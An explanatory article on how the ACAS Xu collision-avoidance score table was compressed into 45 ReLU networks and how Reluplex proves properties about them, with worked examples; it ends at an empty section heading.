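# Formal verification of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance neural networks

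## What is ACAS Xu, and what does verifying a neural network mean?

ACAS Xu, short for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X with a "u" for unmanned, tracks traffic near an unmanned aircraft and issues an instruction to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft becomes a threat. Its decisions come from large tables of numbers that engineers computed in advance. Researchers at Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory trained small neural networks to imitate one early table, and in 2017 a Stanford group used a program named Reluplex to prove mathematical statements about those networks. The networks have been a standard test case for such proofs ever since.

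*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the networks as an early prototype, and they are not the product that a regulator would certify. They deal only with turns, and the table they imitate predates the published ACAS Xu standard.

### TCAS II and its hand-written rules

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It is a last resort when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart, and it works independently of ground equipment. The US Congress made it compulsory for some categories of aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986.

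The *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes the logic of TCAS II. About once a second, the system queries nearby aircraft's transponders, radio units that reply with altitude. It divides the distance to each aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest point of approach. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, a time under 48 seconds normally produces a warning to look for the other aircraft. If the time is under 35 seconds and an altitude check also indicates danger, the crew gets an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". Near the ground, the 35-second threshold falls to 15 seconds. All the instructions are vertical because the older sensors track horizontal position too poorly to support a turn.

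Engineers wrote these thresholds and their many exceptions by hand, and have had to repair them the same way. Version 7.0 could fail to reverse a bad instruction when two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other, as can happen when one crew obeys the controller and the other obeys TCAS. EUROCONTROL counts the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, as one such case. Version 7.1 added a rule for this situation. A more routine weakness is needless alerts. The time calculation assumes every intruder is on a collision course, so crews also receive instructions about aircraft that would have passed at a safe distance.

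### The ACAS X family

The US Federal Aviation Administration has funded a different approach, ACAS X, since 2009. In a 2013 paper on the system, Holland contrasted TCAS's large collection of rules with a lookup table that a computer optimises. The designers now specify how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, rather than what to do in each situation. An optimisation program works out the responses before any aircraft takes off, so the onboard computer only has to look them up.

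Several variants share this design. ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS II for large aircraft, ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches, and ACAS sXu is for small drones. ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft and adds horizontal instructions to the vertical ones.

ACAS Xu flew in tests on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014. In December 2020, RTCA and EUROCAE published its specification in two parallel documents. RTCA's is the 1,935-page *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), or DO-386, and EUROCAE's European counterpart is the *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020), or ED-275. These standards do not themselves authorise flight, and in April 2025 EUROCONTROL reported that ACAS Xu had no approval yet for European airspace. The European Commission (2025) now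 requires larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either version 7.1 of the older logic or ACAS Xa, but exempts unmanned aircraft. EUROCAE has been drafting a revised edition of ED-275, with a target date of June 2026.

The standardised system is much larger than anything the verification researchers have studied. According to the extract of DO-386 that the document seller GlobalSpec publishes, its threat logic has one module for climbs and descents and another for turns, and the two can act together, as in "turn left and climb". In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on ACAS X prototypes. They put the full state spaces of ACAS Xa and Xu at up to 10,000 times the size of those systems' tables.

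### How a decision problem becomes a table of scores

Kochenderfer (2010), in a Lincoln Laboratory report, connected the design of collision-avoidance logic to a standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process. The model has four ingredients:

- a set of states, each a possible situation;
- a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action;
- a reward or cost for each action in each state.

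"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so anything that matters from the past has to be part of the state.

Solving the problem means finding, for each state s and action a, a score Q(s, a): the total reward to expect from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The scores satisfy the equation

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′),

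where R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of arriving in the next state s′, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting where the outcome is known and working backwards.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 100 points and an alert a penalty of 1. In state A, the probability of a near-collision is 0.10 if the aircraft carries on and 0.02 if it turns. Carrying on scores −10 and turning scores −1 − 2 = −3, so turning is better. In a safer state B, the probabilities are 0.005 and 0.001, so the scores are −0.5 and −1.1, and carrying on is better. If carrying on from a state one second earlier leads to A or B with equal chance, its score is the average of their best scores, −1.75. Repeating this calculation over millions of states fills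 the table. Nobody has to write a rule for when an alert is worthwhile, but people still choose the penalties and the model of how aircraft move, and the table can be no better than those choices.

### From a measured state to an advisory

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the horizontal table that the networks approximate. The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid. Seven variables define each state in the table.

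| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder, in feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | speed of the ownship, in feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, in seconds |
| a_prev | the previous advisory |

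The last variable is needed to satisfy the Markov condition, because without it the table could not penalise a sudden switch from left to right. There are five possible advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) means no avoidance turn is needed. Weak left and weak right call for a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right call for 3 degrees per second.

Take an ownship flying at 300 feet per second and an intruder flying at 400. The intruder is 15,000 feet away, about 53 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and its path crosses from left to right at a right angle. Vertical separation is already lost, so τ = 0, and the previous advisory was COC. In other words, the intruder is 9,000 feet ahead and 12,000 feet to the left. Seen from the ownship, it moves backwards at 300 feet per second and to the right at 400. The time to closest approach is

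(9,000 × 300 + 12,000 × 400) / (300² + 400²) = 30 seconds,

by which time both distances have shrunk to zero. If neither aircraft turns, they collide.

To choose an advisory, the system finds the grid point nearest to the measured state and reads off five scores. Because sensors are imperfect, it does this for several plausible states, weights each state's scores by its likelihood and adds up the results. The scores below are illustrative, not taken from the real table. The first state matches the measurement, and the second puts the intruder somewhat closer.

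| Advisory | State 1 (weight 0.7) | State 2 (weight 0.3) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −14 | −30 | −18.8 |
| Weak left | −6 | −20 | −10.2 |
| Weak right | −11 | −24 | −14.9 |
| Strong left | −8 | −10 | **−8.6** |
| Strong right | −12 | −19 | −14.1 |

The system chooses the advisory with the highest weighted score, which here is strong left. State 1 alone would have given weak left, so an imitation of the table has to get the scores roughly right as well as the highest-scoring advisory. A second later, the system repeats the lookup with strong left as the previous advisory.

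Julian and colleagues treat the scores as rewards and choose the advisory with the highest score, while Katz and colleagues treat them as costs and choose the one with the lowest.

### What the networks compute

The horizontal table has 120 million grid points and takes up over two gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. A neural network replaces the table with a fixed formula that calculates the five scores from the state.

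The networks here are of the feed-forward kind, in which numbers pass through a series of layers and never loop back. Each node in a hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output, takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). ReLU stands for rectified linear unit. It leaves a positive number alone (the node is then "active") and replaces a negative one with zero ("inactive"). For a whole layer the rule is

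V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_(i−1) + B_i),

where V_i is the list of values in layer i, W_i a matrix of weights and B_i a list of constants. Training fixes the weights and constants, and after that they do not change. The output layer of the ACAS Xu networks takes a weighted sum without the ReLU, since scores may be negative. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in all, and five outputs. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of τ and a_prev on the grid, which is why those two variables are not among the inputs.

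A much smaller network is enough to explain verification. It has one input, x, and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. For x = 0.8, the nodes are 0.8 and 0, so the output is 0.8. For x = −0.8, they are 0 and 0.8, so the output is again 0.8. The network computes the absolute value of x, whose graph is two straight lines joined at zero. The graphs of larger ReLU networks are also made of flat pieces, but have far more of them.

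### Testing and verification

Testing a network means choosing some inputs, running them and inspecting the outputs. Katz and colleagues cite an earlier practice of testing collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests provide useful evidence about how often a system fails. If it handled 1.5 million independent random encounters without a failure, we could conclude with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about two encounters per million, provided that the simulated encounters resemble real ones. But a particular encounter geometry could still produce a wrong turn every time.

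With the table, an engineer could in principle rule that out by inspection. Every measured state is matched to its nearest grid point, so the table has a finite list of behaviours, and a computer can check its 120 million entries one by one. The network, however, accepts any real number for distance, angle or speed, so there are always untested inputs between two tested ones, and correct answers at both ends do not guarantee a correct answer in the middle. This matters in practice because researchers have repeatedly found networks that change their output after a tiny change in the input. Computers round real numbers, so the network's inputs are finite too, but five 32-bit numbers allow more than 10^48 combinations.

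Verification replaces testing a sample of inputs with a proof about every input in a region. Suppose the small network's input x can be anything from −1 to 1, and its output must never exceed 1.5. A thousand random tests would all pass, but a proof can cover all of the infinitely many inputs in two cases. If x is zero or more, the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1.

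A requirement like this is called a property, a precise statement that every input in a given region must produce an output of a given kind. One property Katz and colleagues checked covers an intruder directly ahead of the ownship. The region is a set of ranges for the five inputs, and the network must never advise COC there.

The solver, the program that does the checking, searches the region for an input that gives COC the lowest, and therefore winning, score. Such an input would violate the property. SAT, for "satisfiable", means that one exists, and the solver supplies it as a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

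A verifier is sound if it never gives a wrong verdict, and complete if it always reaches a verdict when given enough time. The small network shows how a verifier that tracks only the range of each node can be sound but not complete. For x between −1 and 1, each hidden node lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier computes a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. This range is correct but too loose to settle whether the output can exceed 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". Tracking ranges alone misses the fact that the two nodes are never large together. A complete method captures this by considering the active and inactive cases separately, as the proof above did. This takes more time, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every ReLU node, and each ACAS Xu network has 300.

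## How was the score table compressed into 45 networks?

The two-gigabyte horizontal table is a reduced version of a table of hundreds of gigabytes, which was produced by dynamic programming. The engineers made it 180 times smaller by removing grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly. The reduced table has 120 million states with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which take up 2.4 GB at four bytes per number.

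A modern computer could easily hold the table, but certifying new hardware for an aircraft is slow and expensive, so the developers wanted something that would run on computers already in service. These computers have no formal storage limit, but Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 MB, a twentieth of the table's size, would do. Newer avionics have more memory, but still not enough for the table. Christensen and colleagues report 512 MB for the latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer.

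### Why simpler compression fell short

Kochenderfer and Monath (2013), in *Compression of Optimal Value Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, had already shrunk a smaller collision-avoidance table, of 534 MB, by a method now known as block compression. They stored each score in two bytes instead of four, sorted each state's scores, and kept a single copy of any set of scores that occurred more than once. General-purpose compression software made the file even smaller, but it could not retrieve single entries fast enough in flight. Block compression was adequate for the vertical tables of an early version of ACAS Xa. The horizontal table is much larger, and storing its scores in two bytes would only reduce it to 1.2 GB, so removing duplicates would have had to shrink it another tenfold.

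*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) describes an attempt to shrink the table by exploiting symmetry. An encounter with an intruder on the left mirrors one with an intruder on the right, which makes much of the table nearly redundant. The method, called "origami compression", split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous and current advisory, and merged those that were almost the same, mirroring them where necessary. With a strict definition of "almost the same", the result was accurate but took up 812.6 MB. With the loosest definition, it still took up 172.7 MB, and the best advisory changed in more than a tenth of all states.

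Other methods replace the table with a formula or a set of rules. Linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of the seven state variables, had a typical error of 17.9 points. This is about as large as the spread of the scores, so guessing the average score every time would have worked about as well. A decision tree did better. It sorts states with a series of threshold questions, such as whether the intruder is within a certain distance, and stores average scores at the end of each path. More questions make the scores more accurate but need more storage, and trees of up to 100 MB chose the wrong advisory in over 6% of states.

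A neural network of 2.4 MB made a third as many mistakes.

| Method | Size | States where the best advisory changed |
|---|---|---|
| Origami, strictest setting | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| Origami, loosest setting | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |
| Decision trees | up to 100 MB | over 6% |
| Single neural network | 2.4 MB | 2.02% |

### Training the network to keep the right advisory

This first network took all seven state variables as inputs and had about 600,000 parameters (weights and constants), which started at random values. For each batch of 65,536 grid points, the training program compared the network's scores with the table's, summarised the errors in a single number called the loss, and adjusted every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. It went through the whole table 1,200 times, which took four days on four graphics processors.

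Mean squared error, the usual loss for this kind of task, gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory, because the best and second-best scores in a state are often close together and a small error can reverse their order. Cross-entropy, another standard loss, trains the network only to identify the right advisory. It was also unsuitable because the system has to average the scores themselves over several plausible states.

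Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalises an error more heavily if it could change the choice of advisory. There are two such errors: scoring the best advisory too low, and scoring any other advisory too high. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a formula for a later version. If e is the network's score minus the table's score, the loss for one advisory is:

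- 160 · (e² + |e|) if it is the best advisory and the network scores it too low;
- 40 · (e² + |e|) if it is any other advisory and the network scores it too high;
- e² in all other cases.

The first penalty is four times the second because each state has one best advisory and four others. The 2016 version already used this ratio. The |e| term, added later, increases the penalty on small errors, whose squares are close to zero.

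In the previous section's example state, weak left scores −6 and strong left −8. Two networks could each get the other three scores exactly right and be off by 1.5 points on both of these.

| | Table | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | −6 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| Strong left | −8 | −6.5 | −9.5 |
| Advisory chosen | weak left | strong left | weak left |
| Sum of squared errors | | 4.5 | 4.5 |
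| Asymmetric loss | | 750 | 4.5 |

Both networks have the same squared error, although only network A changes the advisory. The asymmetric loss raises network A's penalty to 160 × 3.75 = 600 for weak left and 40 × 3.75 = 150 for strong left, but does not raise network B's.

On the real table, the network reproduced the turning advisories 72–74% of the time when trained with ordinary squared error and 90–94% of the time when trained with the asymmetric loss.

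The overall error is only 2.02% because COC is the right answer in most states and the network rarely gets those wrong. Where the table advises a turn, the network gives a different advisory in 6–10% of states, though some of these differences are mild, such as weak left instead of strong left. The ranking below the top advisory is less reliable. Julian and colleagues found that the network's best two advisories differed from the table's, in identity or order, in 23.83% of states. These differences can matter when the system averages scores over several states.

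All these percentages come from the grid points used to train the network. The aim was to copy a known table, and the grid points are the whole table, so testing the network on its training data was reasonable here, though it is normally a mistake. The percentages don't measure how well the network performs between grid points.

### How the network performed in simulation

The developers then tested the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors. The main measure was the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), conventionally defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. This probability was 1.546 per 10,000 encounters for the table and 1.272 for the network, which is 18% lower. The network also issued alerts in fewer encounters (53.1% against 55.5%) and reversed the direction of a turn slightly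 less often.

Julian and colleagues attribute the network's better performance to smoothness. Its scores change gradually instead of jumping from one grid point to the next as the table's do, and this sometimes leads to an earlier alert. In one encounter they describe, a network alerted seven seconds before the table did and so avoided an NMAC. The explanation is plausible, but the result depends on the choice of encounters. The set concentrated on near misses, and the 2016 paper cautions that the reduction in alerts might not hold in a broader sample of traffic.

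### From one network to 45

The single network took about 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. This was a serious drawback because ACAS Xu can require hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, on old hardware. It may have to deal with up to 30 intruders, consider several plausible states for each, and look ahead to estimate how long an advisory will last.

Julian and colleagues first tried to speed up the network by pruning it. They removed the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrained the network after each step. By the time they had removed 60% of the connections, both the score error and the share of wrong advisories had doubled. Researchers had removed 90% of the connections from image-recognition networks without harm, so this network seems to have had much less spare capacity.

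The group succeeded when it divided the table by previous advisory and by τ, the time to loss of vertical separation, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. The grid has nine values of τ: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds. In flight, the system runs only the network that fits the current τ and previous advisory. Each network reproduces only a forty-fifth of the data, so it can be about 50 times smaller than the original. Evaluating it takes 3% less time than looking up the table.

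At first the 45 networks were less safe than the table. By then the developers had revised the table to discourage split advisories, in which the system declares the aircraft clear of conflict (COC) too early and then has to alert again. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the revised table. Two changes to the training eliminated this difference.

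| | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Split advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.05% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.68% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After the first change | 1.564 | 60.98% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| After both changes | 1.451 | 65.13% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

First, the developers took one penalty out of the training data and had ordinary code subtract it from the network's output instead. The table lowers the score of COC if the system has already issued a turn and the two aircraft would still pass within 4,000 feet of each other on straight paths, so that the alert does not end too soon. This penalty applies in full on one side of the 4,000-foot line and not at all on the other. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope, and trying to fit the jump made its scores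 worse elsewhere too. The code needs only the closest-approach calculation to decide when the penalty applies.

The second change corrected a side effect of the asymmetric loss. Before choosing an advisory, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores with "online costs", which let designers tune the system without recomputing the table. One of them makes it harder to drop a strong turn too early. But the asymmetric loss tends to widen the gap between the best score and the rest, so the adjustments were often too small to change the networks' choice. The developers fixed this by applying the online costs before identifying the best advisory for the loss.

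With both changes, the networks' NMAC rate is 1.4% below the table's, which is closer to a tie than an improvement, and reversals are still 16% more frequent. Other code adjusts the scores after the network computes them, so the advisory that reaches the aircraft is not always the one with the best raw score. A proof about the network alone does not cover this adjustment.

### The size of the final networks

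Julian and colleagues describe networks with 45 nodes in each hidden layer and about 11,000 parameters. The ones that Katz and colleagues verified are slightly larger, with 50 nodes in each of the six hidden layers. Counting weights and constants, the number of parameters is:

- first hidden layer: 5 × 50 + 50 = 300;
- the other five hidden layers: 5 × (50 × 50 + 50) = 12,750;
- output layer: 50 × 5 + 5 = 255.

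Each network has 13,305 weights and biases, so all 45 have 598,725. At four bytes each, these take up about 2.4 MB, which is the same size as the single large network and about a thousandth the size of the table.

The developers split the network for speed, but this also made the later proofs easier. A single network with 600,000 parameters in six equal layers would have roughly 2,000 ReLU nodes, instead of 300 in each of the 45 networks, and so vastly more combinations of active and inactive nodes. But a proof about one network holds only for one value of τ and one previous advisory, so proving a statement about the whole system takes 45 proofs.

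### Highest or lowest score

In the networks that Katz and colleagues verified, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score, not the highest as in the compression papers. (The 2016 paper's formula takes the maximum, but parts of its text refer to costs and to the lowest score as best.) In the illustrative state above, the costs would be 6 for weak left, 8 for strong left and 14 for COC. A program that picked the highest number would declare the aircraft clear of conflict 30 seconds before a collision. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a software tutorial, calls the lowest-score rule unusual and multiplies the last layer by −1 so that standard functions give the right advisory.

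Units can cause similar trouble. The copies of the networks used in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition expect rescaled inputs. According to MathWorks, the user has to subtract 19,791 from the distance in feet and divide the result by 60,261, so 15,000 feet becomes about −0.08.

### HCAS and VCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems, HCAS and VCAS, each with its own table and networks, because parts of ACAS X were still under development and not publicly available. HCAS, the horizontal system, has the same five advisories as the ACAS Xu networks but fixes the speeds of both aircraft, which leaves three inputs. Its 40 networks, one for each combination of eight values of τ and five previous advisories, reduce a 40.6 MB table to 442 KB and give the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. VCAS, the vertical system, has nine advisories about whether to climb or descend,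 and one network for each previous advisory. These nine networks match the table 94.9% of the time. Christensen and colleagues have since trained networks that agree more closely with both the HCAS and VCAS tables. The VCAS networks take up 103 KB and the table 1.22 GB, but the networks assume that the intruder flies level, while the table covers 39 intruder vertical speeds. The networks therefore replace only about 31 MB of the table.

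## How does Reluplex prove a statement about a network?

Reluplex searches a property's input region for a violation and returns SAT or UNSAT. Its name is short for "ReLU with Simplex" because it extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs.

### Turning the question into constraints

Most of a network is a set of linear equations, because each node starts with a weighted sum. To handle the ReLU functions, which are not linear, Katz and colleagues give each ReLU node two variables. The first, b (for "backward-facing"), is the node's weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. The second, f ("forward-facing"), is the value the node passes to the next layer. The constraint f = ReLU(b) connects them.

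For an ACAS Xu network, this gives 5 + 600 + 5 = 610 variables, 305 linear equations (one for each weighted sum), and 300 ReLU constraints.

The property supplies the remaining constraints. Its input region sets a lower and an upper bound on each input. Its output requirement is negated because Reluplex searches for a violation. For the property that the network never advises COC when the intruder is directly ahead, the negation consists of four inequalities that must all hold, requiring COC's score to be no higher than each of the scores for weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right.

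Other properties need several queries. If the network must always advise strong right in some region, any of the other four advisories violates the property by having an equal or lower score at any point there. The user can run one query for each of these four advisories, and the property holds if all four queries return UNSAT.

Without the ReLU constraints, a computer could answer such a query quickly. Linear constraints are convex, meaning that if two points satisfy them, so does every point on the straight line between them. ReLU constraints are not convex, because the pairs b = −1, f = 0 and b = 1, f = 1 both satisfy f = ReLU(b), but their midpoint, b = 0, f = 0.5, does not.

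### How many cases there are

A ReLU constraint becomes linear once the node's state is known. If the node is active, then b ≥ 0 and f = b. If it is inactive, then b ≤ 0 and f = 0. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) explains that each ReLU adds an "either/or" to a problem that would otherwise be linear. The obvious method is to solve a separate linear problem for every combination of states, but 300 ReLUs have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

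Most of these combinations can never occur. In the small network with hidden nodes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), for instance, no input makes both nodes positive. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula for the largest possible number of combinations. Each node in the first layer switches state along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. If there are n such boundaries and d inputs, they divide the space into at most

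C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For 50 nodes and five inputs the sum is 2,369,936, whereas 50 nodes have about 10^15 on/off combinations. Each later layer can divide every existing region into at most 2,369,936 parts again, so six layers allow up to 2,369,936^6, or about 1.8 × 10^38 regions. At a billion regions a second, checking them all would still take more than 10^21 years.

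Typical networks probably have far fewer regions than this maximum. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that the number of regions per unit of input volume is usually at most about the number of nodes raised to the power of the number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 nodes and 5 inputs, that is 300^5, or about 2.4 × 10^12. This rough estimate leaves out constant factors and assumes that the nodes' values do not change too steeply.

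### Why the problem is NP-complete

A better algorithm might avoid going through the cases for some networks, but probably not for all, because the problem is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such algorithm exists.

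The proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem about logical formulas. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes a whole formula true. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use an example with three clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

A small ReLU network can compute how many clauses are true, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false:

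- "not A" becomes 1 − A;
- a clause "p or q or r" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r), which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is;
- the output is the sum of the clauses.

If only A is true, all three clauses are true and the network outputs 3. If C is also true, the second clause fails and the output is 2. The formula can be true exactly when the network can output 3, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

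A network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added extra ReLU nodes to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange found that these nodes let values such as 0.5 through. They instead compute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), the distance of x from ½, and require it to equal ½. Only 0 and 1 meet this condition.

Sälzer and Lange also completed the other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the certificate but had not shown that one with a short enough description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active and which are inactive. The list needs one bit per ReLU, and once it is known, only a linear problem remains.

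This kind of certificate exists only for violations. An UNSAT answer may depend on an enormous number of cases.

Verification can remain hard even when the network has a simple shape. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is still hard in this sense with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the problem NP-complete for deep networks with one input and four nodes in each layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness with four nodes per layer, by making a network simulate a simple computer.

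Fixing both the number of inputs and the number of layers does help. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of regions then grows only as a power of the layer width. The exponent is the number of hidden layers times the number of inputs, which is 6 × 5 = 30 for the ACAS Xu networks. Froese and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case than going through the regions.

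All these results concern the worst case, and the proofs rely on networks built to encode logic problems. A network trained to imitate a fairly smooth table may be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues expected Reluplex to be slow on some networks but hoped it would be fast enough on real ones, just as solvers for logical formulas are often fast enough in practice.

### How simplex works

Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations and keep each variable between its lower and upper bounds. The equations form a table, the tableau. Each row expresses one "basic" variable as a weighted sum of "nonbasic" variables. The algorithm also keeps a current value for every variable. These values always satisfy the equations but may be out of bounds, and simplex corrects them with two operations:

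- an **update** changes the value of a nonbasic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it;
- a **pivot** rearranges an equation so that a basic and a nonbasic variable swap roles, which makes it possible to update the formerly basic one.

For example, let y = p + q, where p and q must lie between 0 and 1 and y must be at least 3. All three start at 0, so y is too low. Because y is basic, simplex first pivots, rewriting the equation as p = y − q, and then updates y to 3. This makes p equal to 3, which is too high. Simplex cannot reduce y, which is already at its lower bound, so it has to increase q. It pivots to q = y − p and updates p to 1, which makes q equal to 2. Now q is too high, y cannot decrease and p cannot increase, so the answer is UNSAT. The equation q = y − p proves this, because it requires q to be at least 3 − 1 = 2, but q may not exceed 1.

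If every variable ends up within its bounds, the answer is SAT and the current values are a solution.

### What Reluplex adds

Reluplex also lets a ReLU's input variable b and output variable f temporarily violate f = ReLU(b). It first uses simplex to bring every variable within its bounds. Then it looks for a pair that violates the equation and repairs it by changing either variable to match the other, pivoting first if necessary. If the repair pushes another variable out of bounds, Reluplex returns to the simplex steps before it looks for the next violating pair.

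Sometimes the repairs repeat without reaching a solution. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, and when the count reaches five, it splits the query into two cases, one in which that ReLU is active and one in which it is inactive. Katz and colleagues chose this threshold by experiment. A solution to either case also solves the original query, which is UNSAT if both cases are. Kuper and colleagues call this approach "lazy" because the program splits only on the ReLUs that need repeated repair and may never have to fix the others as active or inactive in advance.

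### A search that finds a solution

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on the small network with hidden nodes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output y between 0.5 and 1. They describe the output as always identical to the input, but with the weights in their diagram the network computes the absolute value of x. The two are the same for inputs from 0 to 1, so the example still works.

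The hidden nodes have weighted sums b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and the output is y = f₁ + f₂. To put these equations into the tableau, Reluplex introduces three extra variables:

a₁ = −x + b₁,
a₂ = x + b₂,
a₃ = −f₁ − f₂ + y.

The lower and upper bounds of each extra variable are both 0, so the original equations hold whenever all three extra variables are within bounds. Every variable starts at 0. The table shows the values after each step.

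| Step | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a₃ is not 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f₁ ≠ ReLU(b₁) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | a₁ is not 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | a₂ is not 0 |
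| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

1. The output y is nonbasic, so Reluplex updates it to 0.5. This changes a₃ to 0.5 as well.
2. It pivots a₃ with f₁, which gives f₁ = y − f₂ − a₃, and sets a₃ back to 0. Now f₁ is 0.5. All variables are within their bounds, but the first ReLU pair disagrees, since ReLU(0) is not 0.5.
3. It repairs the pair by raising b₁ to 0.5, which pushes a₁ out of bounds.
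4. It pivots a₁ with x, which gives x = b₁ − a₁, and sets a₁ back to 0. The input becomes 0.5. Substituting the new expression for x into the second equation gives a₂ = b₁ + b₂ − a₁, so a₂ becomes 0.5.
5. It pivots a₂ with b₂ and sets a₂ back to 0, so b₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU pair still agrees, because ReLU(−0.5) = 0.

The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5 and y = 0.5. Reluplex repaired one ReLU pair and made no case split. Trying every combination of ReLU states would have required solving up to four linear problems.

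### A search that proves there is no solution

Can this network's output be 1.5 or more when the input ranges from −1 to 1? The earlier proof by cases shows that it cannot, so Reluplex should return UNSAT.

Calculating ranges forward from the input doesn't prove the statement, because the ranges allow f₁ and f₂ to be 1 at the same time. Repairing ReLU pairs can't prove it either, because no solution exists and every repair breaks another constraint.

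Splitting on the first ReLU settles the query, using the same two cases as the earlier proof. If the node is active, x is at least 0, so b₂ = −x is at most 0, f₂ = 0 and y = x. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so f₁ = 0, f₂ = −x and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5, so the answer is UNSAT. Splitting on the first node also determines the state of the second, so only two cases are needed instead of four.

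### Reducing the number of splits

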